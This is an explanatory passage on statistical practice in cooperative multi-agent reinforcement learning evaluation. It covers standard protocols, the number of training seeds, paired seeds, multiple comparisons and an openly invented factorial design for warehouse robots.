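Much of this field's advice on statistics comes from *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022), which examined 75 papers published between 2016 and 2022. The papers reported very different win rates for QMIX on the same StarCraft maps. On one map, MMM2, differences in game version and training length explained part of the variation, but papers that used the same version and training length still reported different win rates. A third of the 75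 papers gave no measure of uncertainty.

The choice of maps could also change the conclusion. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the data from the original StarCraft benchmark, in which QMIX had beaten VDN across 14 maps. On a selection of six maps, a typical number for papers at the time, the two algorithms performed equally well and VDN learned faster.

They proposed a standard protocol:

1. Train each algorithm 10 times on each task, by default for 2 million steps.
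2. Pause every 10,000 steps and play 32 test episodes.
3. After training, play 320 episodes with the best joint policy found at any pause.
4. Rescale the returns on each task to run from 0 to 1, and combine tasks using the interquartile mean, which is the average after discarding the top and bottom quarters of the scores.
5. Add a 95% bootstrap confidence interval. To calculate it, draw runs at random from each task's results, with repeats allowed, and recompute the mean. Repeat this many times, and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the means.

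The extra episodes in step 3 matter because the best of 200 noisy scores is probably partly due to luck. The interquartile mean limits the effect of a few extreme runs, but it can also hide failures. If six of eight runs score 10 and two score 0, the ordinary mean is 7.5 and the interquartile mean is 10. At that rate, a company that trains its robots once has a one-in-four chance of getting a policy that fails, so it needs to see the individual runs as well.

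Evaluation practice changed little at first. *How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) added 29 papers from April to December 2022 to an earlier set. Of the new papers, 31% reported no measure of uncertainty, compared with 33.8% of the earlier papers, and fewer included independent learners as a baseline. The protocol appeared in 2022, too late to influence most of these papers.

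Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues (2024), in *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL*, found similar problems in a newer area, where agents learn only from recorded data. The five papers they examined most often used five training runs, and no StarCraft map appeared in all five papers. The papers also gave quite different baseline algorithms nearly the same name. When Formanek and colleagues carefully implemented simple baselines, they matched or beat the best published results on 35 of 47 datasets.

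Statistical practice in work from 2026 is mixed. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (November 2026) uses 12 paired training runs and corrects for multiple comparisons. *Cooperating with Future Collaborators* (October 2026) makes 60 comparisons with five training runs each, and states that it does not correct its intervals. If none of the 60 differences were real, about three would still look significant at the usual 5% level. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues ran one simulation per condition for most of their tests of language-model agents because of the cost. These examples show that better practice is feasible, but they are too few to show how common it is.

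### How many runs

The sample size of an evaluation is the number of independent runs. For trained agents, this means training runs, each with its own random seed. Playing 320 test episodes instead of 32 gives a more precise score for one trained team, but does not show how another training run would turn out. Similarly, 625 language-model agents in one simulation are not 625 independent samples, because they influence one another. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling agents when they had only one run. When they had several, they resampled whole runs first, which also captures the variation between runs.

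How many runs are enough depends on the size of the difference. If scores vary between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ needs roughly

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each method. A difference of one standard deviation takes 16 runs, and a quarter of one takes 256. This helps to reconcile two pieces of advice that seem to conflict. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports that confidence intervals narrowed from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, and concludes that further seeds add little on most tasks. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, finds that reliably identifying the best algorithm can take hundreds or thousands of seeds. A handful of seeds can reveal a large difference, but leading algorithms often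 differ by much less.

An evaluation that makes many comparisons needs more runs for each one. In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026), all five runs under one set of rules scored higher on several measures than all five runs under another. If the rules made no difference, a separation this complete would occur by chance in 2 of 252 cases, a p-value of 0.008. Correcting for 15 comparisons raises the p-value to 0.12, which is not significant. Complete separation gives the lowest p-value this test can produce, so five runs per set of rules were too few to reach significance after the correction.

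Evaluators can reduce the number of runs they need by pairing, which means running both methods on the same seeds and analysing the difference for each seed, so that luck common to both cancels out. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, shows that if the two methods' scores have correlation $\rho$ across seeds and equal variance, $r$ paired runs give about the same precision as $r/(1-\rho)$ unpaired ones. Sharma compared a simulated economy of 100 households with and without a basic income, using 44 runs. In one version, wealth inequality fell by 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paired interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027, while the unpaired interval included zero. Output showed no clear change in either analysis, so a study that measured only output would have missed the effect on inequality.

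The correlation for inequality in that version was 0.96, probably because the two conditions differed in only one policy. With two different learning algorithms, results from the same seed may be uncorrelated. Pairing then brings no benefit, and it makes the estimate less precise if the correlation is negative.

### A design with 12 settings

The company varies three assumptions. Robots see either the whole floor or nine cells, they train independently or with a central critic, and there are two, four or eight of them. This makes $2 \times 2 \times 3 = 12$ settings. Testing two methods with 10 seeds each in every setting takes $12 \times 2 \times 10 = 240$ training runs. Both methods must be able to train in either way, and both should get the same amount of tuning. The company also has to choose what to hold fixed as it adds robots, and it chooses the size of the floor.

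The invented results below show how many more shelves per robot per hour the new method delivers than the standard one:

| View | Training | 2 robots | 4 robots | 8 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole floor | Independent | +1.0 | +1.2 | +1.1 |
| Whole floor | Central | +1.0 | +1.1 | +1.2 |
| Nine cells | Independent | +0.8 | +0.4 | −2.1 |
| Nine cells | Central | +1.0 | +0.6 | −1.9 |

On average, the new method delivers 0.45 more shelves. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% interval is about 0.07 to 0.83, so researchers who reported only the average would conclude that the new method is significantly better. With eight robots and the small view, however, it delivers about two fewer shelves.

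This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one assumption depends on another. To measure it, the company first averages over the two kinds of training. Going from two robots to eight then raises the new method's advantage by 0.15 with the full view and lowers it by 2.9 with the small view. The interaction is the second change minus the first, −3.05, with an interval of about −4.9 to −1.2. This interval is about five times as wide as the one for the overall average, so a design that measures an average well may still miss a moderate interaction.

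The company can also make its decision from the table, but not from the average. With eight robots, the new method gains 1.15 shelves while the cameras work and loses 2.0 while they don't, so it is better overall if the network is down less than about 37% of the time. This assumes that switching between views during a shift causes no further trouble, which would need a separate test.

### When compute is short

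At nine hours per run, the average for MAA2C in the warehouse tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, 240 runs would occupy one machine for 90 days. There are several ways to reduce the number:

| Design | Settings | Runs | Interval around the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 12 | 240 | ±1.9 |
| Central training only | 6 | 120 | ±2.6 |
| Central training only, with two or eight robots | 4 | 80 | ±2.6 |
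| Full design with three seeds | 12 | 72 | ±3.4 |
| One change at a time from a starting point | 5 | 100 | Not measurable |

Changing one assumption at a time is a tempting but risky shortcut, because it can miss effects that appear only when assumptions change together. Suppose the company starts with two robots that see the whole floor and are trained centrally, then changes the view, the training or the number of robots while keeping the rest fixed. The new method wins in all five settings, by 1.0 to 1.2 shelves. The ranking reverses only when there are eight robots with a small view, a combination these tests never include.

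Cutting seeds is also a poor choice. With three seeds, the interval around an interaction of −3.05 includes zero, and the company still needs 72 runs. With eight more runs, it could test four settings with 10 seeds each and detect the interaction. It would not learn how the methods compare when there are four robots, or whether the result holds when robots train independently. If the company later lets the robots learn on the job, it will have to test that first.
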